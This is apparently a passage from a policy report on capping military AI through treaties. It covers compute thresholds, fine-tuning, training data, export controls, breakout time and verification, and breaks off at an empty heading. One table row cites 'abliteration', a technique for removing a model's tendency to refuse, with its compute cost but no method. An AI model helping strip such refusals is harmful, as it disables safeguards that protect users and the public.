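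The word "primarily" left a gap in the American order. Epoch AI points out that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could learn from all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still avoid the lower threshold, because most of its data would be ordinary text. A threshold for models trained "primarily" on military data would have the same gap, because a developer could mix a million labelled pictures of tanks into a much larger collection of ordinary photographs.

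Computing power also may not have been the right thing to measure. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, suggests that the supply and quality of data hold biology models back more than computing power does, and that computing power may matter even less for misuse.

### Training compute for narrow systems

A separate military threshold would have to be close to the amount of computation that military systems need. Armed forces seldom publish this, so civilian systems that do similar work are the best available guide. The table compares some widely cited estimates with the thresholds in the MIRI draft, which requires approval above 10^22 FLOP and bans training above 10^24 FLOP.

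| System | Task | Training FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Naming objects in photographs | 5 × 10^17 | No oversight |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | Naming objects in photographs | 3 × 10^18 | No oversight |
| AlphaFold | Predicting protein shapes | 2 × 10^20 | No oversight |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Playing the board game Go | 3 × 10^23 | Approval needed |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Modelling proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Approval needed |
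| ESM3 (2024) | Designing proteins | 10^24 | On the borderline |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Modelling DNA | 2 × 10^24 | Banned |

All of these are far below Aguirre's cap of 10^27. The AlphaFold figure is uncertain because it comes from his comparison with GPT-4. Asimov Press reports that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much computation as AlphaFold, which would put AlphaFold at around 10^22. Aguirre and Asimov Press may be describing different versions of AlphaFold.

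The figure for ResNet-50 is easy to reconstruct. The network performs about 8 billion FLOP to process one photograph, and training takes roughly three times that. Its developers' standard data set had 1.28 million photographs, and a typical training run goes through them 90 times:

8 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) finds that the record-setting models of 2009 to 2016, when machines became good at recognising images, took between 6 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP to train. Finding small vehicles in satellite photos requires larger images and networks, but even a thousand times as much computation would stay below 10^22 FLOP.

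The game-playing program AlphaGo Zero needed about 100,000 times as much computation to train as the image classifier ResNet-50, because it learned by playing millions of games against itself. An AI that learned air combat or fleet tactics in a simulator might need a similar amount, so a compute threshold could restrict it much more than it would restrict a target recogniser.

### What sixteen chips can do

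The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The computation that such a cluster can perform is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in a common number format, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues give a week and two years. Their figures are consistent with using 50% of the chip's capacity in a less precise number format, in which it runs about twice as fast.

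At the slower rate, the cluster could train a recogniser the size of ResNet-50 in eight minutes and a model the size of AlphaFold, on the lower estimate, in nine hours. In a year it could train about twenty models at just under 10^22 FLOP each, perhaps one for each type of sensor or target. Training AlphaGo Zero would take about a year and a half. An army could also own many such clusters if it kept them in separate places and unconnected.

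A lower threshold for military models would not solve this problem. The threshold would have to be around 10^18 FLOP to cover an image recogniser like ResNet-50. A single H100 can do that much computation in about 40 minutes, and a good gaming graphics card can do it in several hours. Inspectors would have to monitor almost every powerful computer in the country, and they would need to see the training data to know whether a training run was military.

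No cluster can exceed its chips' peak speed, so an inspector who knows how many chips a state has and how long they have run can calculate a firm upper limit on the total computation. Test scores don't provide such a limit, because an owner can deliberately lower them.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on adapting large existing models, shows how loose that limit can be. Its largest model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the upper estimate based on hardware alone was 7.1 × 10^23. The common assumption that chips achieve 30% of their peak speed would have given an estimate of about 2.1 × 10^23, less than half the true figure. An honest state would want its limit set well above its real needs so that the upper estimate did not put it in breach.

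### Algorithmic progress

A fixed threshold also weakens with time, because better methods achieve the same result with less computation. The estimate behind the MIRI draft is that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If this continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would become steadily easier to train on the 16 unmonitored chips:

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
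|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 200 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days |

After a little more than four years, the model would need less than 10^22 FLOP and would not require permission. A state in a hurry would do better to wait. If it started now, it would finish in five years, but if it waited 18 months for better methods, it would finish about two and a half years from now.

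The threefold rate is an estimate for general language models, and narrow systems may improve more slowly. OpenAI researchers calculated in 2020 that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The MIRI draft's research restrictions could slow progress further, but they do not cover work on specific applications, and a technique that reduces the computation needed to train a medical image recogniser will often work for a military one.

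Negotiators could lower the threshold on a schedule. If it fell threefold a year from 10^22, it would be about 1.2 × 10^20 after four years, which 16 H100s reach in five hours. By then the rule would cover many university laboratories and small companies with no military work. Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to update the definition regularly. In a treaty, every reduction would need either a rival's consent or a formula agreed in advance.

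*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) goes further and calls the 10^26 figure arbitrary. It argues that computation may be a poor measure of the risk governments want to control, since efficient training can produce capable models on modest hardware. It proposes that regulators look at the data instead. This criticism is stronger for narrow military AI than for superintelligence, because a good target recogniser has never needed the huge clusters that frontier general models still require.

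### Fine-tuning a permitted model

An army can fine-tune a network that somebody else has trained, adjusting its weights on a smaller set of examples than training from scratch would require. A network that already recognises trucks, roads and shadows only has to learn what a particular missile launcher looks like.

Fine-tuning existing models is routine in other fields. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 biology models in its survey were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, including 58 from a single family of protein models, ESM-2.

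The cost depends on how much the developer wants to change. *Thomson* gives figures for several pieces of work on B200 chips, which are faster than H100s:

| Work | Chips and time | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests | 8 chips, 15 minutes | 4.9 × 10^18 |
| Training a model to prefer answers that follow written principles | 16 chips, 3 hours | 1.2 × 10^20 |
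| Full adaptation of the smaller model | 35,000 chip-hours | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Full adaptation of the larger model | 88,000 chip-hours | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The MIRI draft would not require permission for the first two. If its limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training covered all the stages, both full adaptations would exceed it, and the limit would restrict an army that wanted to rebuild a model thoroughly.

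Most military adaptations would probably be smaller. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a word fragment). Suppose an intelligence agency fine-tuned a model with 30 billion weights on 100 million tokens of intercepted messages. The training would use about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP and take 47 minutes on the 16 H100s. Under the limit of 10^22 FLOP, the agency could use 55 billion tokens, roughly the text of 400,000 books.

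A treaty would therefore need a counting rule for fine-tuned models. If only the new computation counted, almost every military adaptation would be legal. California's law adds the computation used in later fine-tuning to that used in the original training. Under that rule, a military threshold of 10^23 operations would forbid any military version of gpt-oss-120B, because training the original model took about 5 × 10^24. This would in effect limit use, since a hospital could legally run weights that an army could not. To enforce it, inspectors would have to find out what the army was running on its own computers.

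Fine-tuning undermines a separate military limit most when the general limit is loose. Suppose a treaty adopted Aguirre's training limit of 10^27 operations for civilian models and set 10^23 for military ones. An army barred from training a large model could take a civilian one, trained with up to 10,000 times as much computation, and adapt it in an afternoon. A strict general limit would at least prevent the training of new, stronger base models.

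### Could data be scarcer than chips?

A target recogniser needs little computation but many examples, usually with labels that mark which objects are tanks, trucks or decoys. If only a few states had those examples, data might be a better thing to limit than computing power. The supply varies a good deal between types of sensor:

| Data | Where it comes from | Prospects for a limit |
|---|---|---|
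| Satellite photographs | Companies sell them, and public sets include labelled vehicles | Poor |
| Radar images | Aircraft, satellites and some public research sets | Poor |
| Combat video | Armies at war record it in large amounts | Poor for the armies that have it, better for others |
| Sonar recordings of submarines | A few navies collect them in secret | Better, but hard to check |

Companies sell satellite images. Grey Dynamics' *NGA Takes GEOINT Public* reports that in January 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency chose 13 companies to supply imagery and analysis under a $200 million contract. American defence agencies have also published labelled images. The xView set of 2018 contains about a million labelled objects in satellite photographs, and the MSTAR set from the 1990s contains radar images of Soviet vehicles such as the T-72 tank.

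Labels are not especially scarce either. If a person needs ten seconds to mark an object, a million labels take about 2,800 hours, or about 18 months of full-time work for one person. Labeling radar and sonar data requires experts, who work more slowly and cost more, but a state wealthy enough to operate submarines can afford to hire them.

Combat video shows real camouflage, smoke and damaged vehicles that staged pictures lack, but it is harder to get in peacetime. A Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of drone video by late 2024, its founder told Reuters. States with such archives could agree not to share them, which would slow other countries' work on military AI but would not reassure Ukraine and Russia about each other.

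Sonar is the most promising case, and it also bears on nuclear stability. A navy normally has to get close to a rival's missile submarine at sea to learn what it sounds like. No company sells such recordings, and a state that never collected them would struggle to train a reliable detector. The submarine's owner can also make old recordings less useful by changing the propeller or quietening the machinery.

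A cap on the archives would be almost impossible to check, since years of recordings fit in a cupboard and a navy could keep a secret copy. A limit on collecting new recordings might work better. Two nuclear powers could agree to keep their submarines and listening equipment away from each other's submarine bases, where the home navy has the best chance of noticing an intruder. This would not remove the recordings navies already have. Strategists discussed sanctuaries for missile submarines during the Cold War, but nobody appears to have proposed them as a limit on AI.

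States could also replace some real data with simulations. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, because the rules of Go let a computer generate perfect examples. A simulator can produce millions of pictures of a tank from every angle once its designers have an accurate model of the tank. A simulator would be less useful for a new submarine whose sound is known only to its own navy. A data limit would therefore have the greatest effect on systems whose targets are hardest to simulate.

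Biological AI models show a weakness in leaving dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 excluded certain viral and other pathogen sequences from the training data. Epoch AI notes that when a model's weights are public, other people can fine-tune it on the missing data and recover the ability. Evo 2's weights and training code are public, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. An army could just as easily fine-tune a general image model on pictures of weapons that had been left out of its training data.

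Governments control much of the most sensitive data. Biden's order told federal agencies to check their data, before releasing it, for anything that could help develop weapons of mass destruction or autonomous cyber-attack capabilities, including by training AI. Such a review keeps data from outsiders but does not limit how a government uses its own data.

### The export control on geospatial software

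The United States has also tried to control the software used to train image-recognition systems. On 6 January 2020, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain programs of this kind to any country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) gives the usual legal ground for such controls, which is that the items may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy justifies control.

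The rule covered programs "specially designed" to train deep convolutional networks, if the purpose was "to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery and point clouds". A convolutional network recognises patterns by sliding small filters across an image, and a point cloud is a set of coordinates that describes a surface. The software also had to do all four of the following:

- provide a graphical interface in which users mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, to extract "positive and negative samples of an object of interest";
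- reduce pixel variation through "scale, color, and rotational normalization on the positive samples";
- train the network to detect the object from those samples;
- find objects in new imagery "by matching the rotational pattern" of the samples.

The control was very narrow because it applied only to programs that met all four conditions. The law firm WSGR advised that a program that failed any one of them probably needed no licence under this rule, though separate programs that together met all four probably did. A developer could therefore leave out the graphical interface and have users mark objects in a text file. The rule did not cover satellite images, finished recognisers or chips, and it did not limit what American forces could build.

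The control was also temporary. It would last a year, with two possible one-year extensions while the United States sought agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group whose rules on intrusion software had caused trouble. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the pandemic kept the group from meeting formally in 2020 and left too little time for the proposal in 2021. That notice extended the control for the last time, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension would have needed a special finding by a senior official and a published notice.

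The geospatial control seems to have lapsed in January 2023, although the regulation still lists it. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, shows the same 2023 end date and no amendment since January 2022. Entries can evidently stay in the table long after their end dates, since it still includes an epoxy resin whose control was due to end in 2016. After January 2023, the software would fall into a residual category of items that exporters can usually ship without a licence, except to embargoed countries and barred buyers.

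Even if the control had continued, its wording would have become outdated. Many newer image recognisers use transformers, the design behind most language models, instead of convolutional networks. The definition would not have covered a program that trained only transformers, even if it found missile launchers better than any program that was covered.

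## How quickly could a state break out of the caps?

Breakout time is how long a compliant state would need to acquire a militarily significant forbidden capability. If it is very short, a cap gives rivals little protection even while everyone obeys it, because a state could break out before anyone reacted. Governments applied the concept most thoroughly in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany.

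### How the Iran deal bought a year

For the negotiators, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors usually need less than 5%, and bombs need about 90%. Iran raises the share with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. The time depends on how much work the centrifuges can do, how much uranium Iran has in stock and how enriched it already is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

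The enrichment level matters because most of the effort goes into the early stages. A country that has reached 20% has done about 90% of the work needed to reach weapon grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The deal therefore limited centrifuges, the uranium stockpile and the enrichment level together. The table combines the association's breakout estimates with figures from Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

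| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 19,000 of various types | 5,060 of the oldest type |
| Enriched uranium | 12,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Highest enrichment level | Nearly 20% | 3.67% |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | About 12 months |

A rough calculation reproduces the 12 months. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb's worth takes about 5,400 units, and the permitted stock already embodied about 900 of them. Each of the permitted centrifuges did roughly 0.9 units of work a year:

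(5,400 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

Iran could keep its surplus centrifuges in storage, but reinstalling them would have taken time. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* notes that even when Iran was expanding quickly, from 2011 to 2013, it installed only 5,000 to 6,000 machines a year, and that centrifuges tend to break if technicians hurry.

### What the one-year figure left out

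The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. Before the deal was complete, FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that inspectors might miss a large stock of undeclared centrifuges. The Washington Institute, a think tank, described a mixed route in which Iran would partly enrich uranium at a known plant and finish enriching it at a small hidden one. The US government itself thought Iran was more likely to use covert sites, which the estimate did not cover.

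The estimate also covered only the uranium. American intelligence agencies thought the other steps towards a weapon would take Iran about a year, but Iran could do them while producing the uranium, so the total was still about a year. A single untested bomb would be a poor deterrent, though, and building several would have taken longer.

The deal broke down publicly. The United States left in May 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required. Estimates of Iran's breakout time fell to between three and six months by June 2020 and to as little as one week by March 2022. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week". Yet a public US assessment that year found that Iran was not building a bomb. Breakout time measures only what a state could do, and Iran's leaders evidently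 had other reasons to hold back.

American officials also concluded that returning to the old limits would no longer restore the full one-year breakout time, because Iran's engineers had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. This problem would be worse for AI, because most of what a state gains by breaking a cap is knowledge and files.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second campaign began in February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency still cannot verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which it would normally check every month. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA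 increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing destroyed much of Iran's capacity but also made it much harder for outsiders to judge what Iran could still do.

### Detection, response and breakout

The year was meant to give other governments time to notice a dash for the bomb and stop it. A cap is useful in this sense only if:

detection time + response time < breakout time

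JINSA (2022), a Washington group that works on American and Israeli security, warned that a breakout time below two months could prevent both detection and an effective response. The warning concerned a programme with large known plants and, at the time, inspectors in the country.

No published estimate appears to give a breakout time for a cap on military AI. One can be built up from five stages:

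1. **Obtain computing power:** buy, build or redirect enough chips.
2. **Train:** produce a new model or fine-tune an existing one.
3. **Test:** find out whether the system works well enough to rely on.
4. **Install:** load it onto weapons or connect it to the people who will use it.
5. **Produce hardware:** make any drones, sensors or processors that the system needs.

Adding up the time each stage takes gives an upper estimate of breakout time, since a state may run some stages in parallel, as Iran could have done with its bomb design. The total should exclude any stage that the treaty lets a state finish beforehand.

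### Two worked cases

The first case involves 8,000 small drones from the imaginary army described earlier. Their guidance modules take over once a pilot has chosen a target. A treaty forbids the drones to choose their own targets, but the modules are powerful enough to run software that would let them. The army already has the few chips it needs to fine-tune a target recogniser, which takes a day. It then tests the result for two weeks. Fifty technicians each update ten drones an hour, so they finish the fleet in 16 working hours.

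In the second case, a state wants a cyber-attack model stronger than any that exists, which would break a generality limit as well as a domain cap. The state has no data centre large enough to train one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. All the other times in the table are illustrative assumptions.

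| Stage | Drone fleet | New cyber-attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain computing power | None needed | 12 months |
| Train | 1 day | 3 months |
| Test | 14 days | 2 months |
| Install | 1 day | 1 month |
| Produce hardware | None needed | None needed |
| **Total** | **16 days** | **18 months** |

The estimated breakout time for drones depends almost entirely on testing. If a research exemption let the army test the software in advance, breakout would take a day. Doubling the training time or halving the number of technicians would make little difference.

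The breakout time for the cyber-attack model depends mostly on how long the data centre takes to build. Finke also reports that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months. This is probably xAI's Colossus in Memphis, since BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the company's statement that it finished Colossus in 122 days. But xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to start from bare ground. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. The total time for the cyber-attack model could therefore be between 10 months and about four years.

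The breakout time falls to six months if the state already has a suitable data centre for permitted work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves existing chips in use under monitoring, and they concede that a country might break out quickly and leave others little time to stop it.

If each H100 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a gigawatt can power about 700,000 of them. At 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A training run at that rate would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks. The state would still need months to turn that training into a dependable weapon, but an inspector who discovered the run after a day would be too late to prevent a breach of the lower limit.

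Existing models shorten the training stage, much as uranium already enriched to 20% shortens the route to a bomb. A state that fine-tunes an existing model starts with nearly all of the computation done, although it may still lack the skill or data to turn the model into a weapon.

### Would anyone notice in time?

A gigawatt data center is hard to hide while it is being built. Epoch AI tracks construction with satellite images, and low-resolution ones are available about every three days unless clouds block the view. It assumes that a site needs about 150 days after the roof is finished to start operating. Even an observer who missed the foundations would therefore usually have several months' warning, but couldn't tell from images of the roof what the owner will train inside.

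Suppose rivals need three months to detect and confirm a forbidden project and six months to respond, perhaps by restarting a programme of their own. For the drones, suppose inspectors check the software at every depot once a month and the rival needs two weeks to deploy countermeasures. The condition then gives these results:

| Breakout route | Breakout time | Detection and response | Enough time? |
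|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, software tested in advance | 1 day | Up to 44 days | No |
| Drones, software not yet tested | 16 days | Up to 44 days | No |
| New model, suitable data centre exists | 6 months | 9 months | No |
| New model, fastest build so far | 10 months | 9 months | Barely |
| New model, fastest planned gigawatt build | 18 months | 9 months | Yes |

More frequent inspections would not make the drone cap enforceable. Countering a one-day breakout would require inspectors to monitor the software continuously and the rival to react within hours. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons to face severe political challenges. Requiring a permanent monitor in every drone would be an especially detailed form of such regulation.

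A failed test matters less if both sides can break out equally fast. A rival with similar drones could install its own update a day after learning of the breach, so the first army's lead would be brief. The main danger is a surprise attack, in which the rival learns of the new software only when the drones arrive. If breakout takes one day, a limit meant to restrain both armies throughout a long war would probably be abandoned in the first week.

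States may also leave a treaty legally, after giving notice. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an agreement on frontier AI, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had obtained enough chips and begun to build. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 earlier treaties. For a narrow cap, four months' warning would help only if the treaty also banned preparation during the notice period. Otherwise the departing state could openly train and test its software, then install it on the day it left.

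### A window that shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) formalizes the condition for a pause in general AI. In its example, the leading country stops six months ahead of its rival. A rival that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer copy much from a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep buying chips during the pause, and the total doubles every six months, so a rival that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

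Breakout from narrow caps would also get faster over time as armies acquired more chips, more drones and better permitted models, each of which would shorten one of the five stages. An estimate of breakout time made when the treaty was signed would need regular revision, as the Iranian one did when better centrifuges appeared.

Gan's model also suggests that monitoring can deter cheating without being anywhere near certain to catch it. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. If a cheat would face a race once caught, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance p of being caught in time satisfies:

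(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 = 2.5

This gives a p of about 32%. Gan assumes the payoffs and has no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which a government worried about its nuclear command network is unlikely to accept. By his formula, cutting that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in this example would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

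### The *Mogami* cruisers

The calculations so far assume that a state starts preparing only when it decides to break out. Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers show how much a state can prepare beforehand. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set separate limits for cruisers with guns above 155 millimetres and those with smaller guns. Japan had used up its allowance for cruisers with the larger guns but could still build ones with smaller guns.

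According to Navypedia's *MOGAMI light / heavy cruisers*, the naval staff wanted four ships with fifteen 155-millimetre guns in five triple turrets, designed so that dockyards could quickly replace these with twin turrets for 203-millimetre guns. The ships entered service between 1935 and 1937, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. From January 1939 to April 1940, the navy rearmed all four with ten of the larger guns each. It reused the old turrets, some of them on the *Yamato*-class battleships, according to NavWeaps.

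Japan cheated on the ships' size, declaring a displacement of 8,500 tonnes when the 1931 design had already reached 9,500. Under its plan for the guns, however, the cruisers carried legal weapons for as long as the treaty lasted, so an inspector who measured the barrels would have found nothing wrong.

The conversion still took more than a year and needed new turrets and dockyard time. An army could also design a drone fleet for later conversion, and could convert it far faster. It would fit a processor more powerful than the permitted software needs, leave memory free for a second program and develop that program as research. A data-centre owner could likewise build an empty hall with a large power connection and order the chips later. The Iran deal similarly left 1,044 centrifuges installed for non-nuclear work, and the Washington Institute warned that Iran might be able to return them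 to uranium enrichment quickly.

A treaty could guard against planned conversion with the rule suggested earlier, which counts every armed drone as autonomous until its owner shows that it is not. A drone with a capable processor would then count as autonomous, whatever software it carried.

### Buying more time

The Iran deal lengthened breakout mainly by removing equipment and material that take a long time to replace. Doing the same for small drones would add very little time. If the treaty banned the guidance modules outright and inspectors destroyed them all, a factory that made 1,000 a day could re-equip the 8,000 drones in eight days. Until then, the army would be without a legal function that helps a drone hit its target when the enemy jams the radio. Removal works better for large autonomous aircraft and ships, because factories need months or years to build them.

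Decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them would work best for slowing a breakout in general AI. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They chose to rely on monitoring and enforcement instead because they want people to keep the benefits of present AI. Decommissioning would also have a very high direct cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

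Plan A, the 2026 scheme for a negotiated slowdown, would keep the chips but let each side remove the other's if the deal failed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of its developers, explains that new American data centres would go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada. Neither country could defend its machines so close to its rival, so each would destroy them as it withdrew. Both would then fall back on "cold storage", smaller reserves of chips in proportions agreed beforehand. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that rivals could hold kill switches for each other's data centres. It also says the first verification hardware might raise the cost of each data centre by 0.1 to 1%.

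This is ingenious, but it requires both governments to put their most valuable computers within reach of an enemy. It also works only if the destruction happens. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that chips accumulated during the deal would make any later race to superintelligence faster and more dangerous than with no deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts the problem and cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The estimate is a judgement, but the United States left the Iran nuclear deal after less than three years.

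These measures would do little about target recognisers, because they need so few chips. Faster detection helps in every case, but it costs more. In Gan's example, cooperation remains possible for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. His costs include only resources, not the risk that closer inspection might expose military secrets.

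A state can also shorten its own response time. It could stockpile jammers and interceptors, which would weaken a sudden drone attack without breaking a cap on autonomy. Or it could keep a tested update ready for its own fleet and install it as soon as a rival cheated. This would deter a breach more cheaply than continuous inspection, but both armies would then always be one day away from breaking the treaty.

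## Can compliance be checked without exposing military secrets?

Faster detection usually takes closer inspection, and an inspector who sees enough to prove that a state is complying may also see where its forces are weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. Vaynman is also one of the two political scientists behind the "AI cartel".

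### When enough inspection is too much

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why they don't, because a state that meant to comply could let inspectors go wherever they liked.

They set out the problem as a game between two states. One could arm in secret. The other monitors it and can respond with sanctions, an attack or new weapons of its own. In each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability τ. An agreement rewards the first state for staying unarmed, and S is the most that this reward can be worth. G is how much better off the state would be newly armed than caught and punished. Leaving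 out a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter cheating if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the chance that the monitor finds out multiplied by the reward the cheat would lose. With made-up values of 8 for S, 1 for k, 20% for λ and 20 for G, the monitor needs about a 22% chance of detecting an attempt. If the forbidden weapon were worth twice as much, the monitor would need about an 84% chance.

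More access raises the chance of detecting cheating, but it also shows the monitor where to strike and which weaknesses to exploit. Beyond some point, the monitor would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than that, no agreement is possible.

In the model, inspections that revealed only whether each side was complying would always make an agreement possible, even on a weapon that one side could acquire quickly and the other could counter only slowly. The slower side would be just as exposed without an agreement, and both would save money with one. This qualifies the earlier breakout calculations, because a cap that a state can break in a day offers little protection but isn't necessarily worse than no cap. The argument depends on the rival learning of a breach at once and maintaining its defences in the meantime.

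### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security service that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. At the time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam may also have withheld cooperation because he doubted that the United States would ever lift sanctions, whatever the inspectors found. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

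Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through the years it took to build, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, because aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers and governments could call up trained conscripts. Britain objected to inspections. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that they might reveal that Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

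In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The INF Treaty became possible after the negotiators agreed on a narrower method, which was to monitor a missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type but did not reveal the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

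The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and the evidence that officials worried about spying is stronger than the evidence that this worry decided each outcome. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe fits the theory fairly well, because it let inspected countries cover sensitive equipment and close off rooms too small for a tank.

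### An inspector in a military data centre

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the limited activity is small, quick and surrounded by other secrets. They compare a ban on making fissile material with a ban on turning it into a weapon. Fissile material is made slowly in a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without learning much else. Turning it into a weapon is a small job that a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. The Iran deal accordingly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

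A limit on AI generality is like a ban on making fissile material, because training a huge general model takes a large, conspicuous data centre. A cap on narrow military AI is more like a ban on assembling the weapon. Suppose two states have agreed not to build AI that locates each other's missile submarines, and an inspector arrives at a naval data centre.

| What the inspector asks for | What it shows about compliance | What else it may reveal |
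|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most computation the site could do | How far the state could expand military computing in a crisis |
| Records of power and use | Whether the chips did more work than declared | When the navy is busy and how often its equipment fails |
| Traffic between chips | Whether they worked together on one large task | How the navy organises its computing |
| Code and model weights | What kind of system the navy trained | Methods and finished systems that a rival could copy |
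| Training data | Whether the system learned from submarine recordings | Which submarines the navy has recorded, and how well |

Chip counts and power records would help enforce a limit on huge training runs, but they would not show what a small model was for. An inspector would need the code and data to learn that. If the data included sonar recordings, a rival that saw them would learn which of its own submarines were too noisy and could start to make them quieter.

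### What the proposed tools can detect

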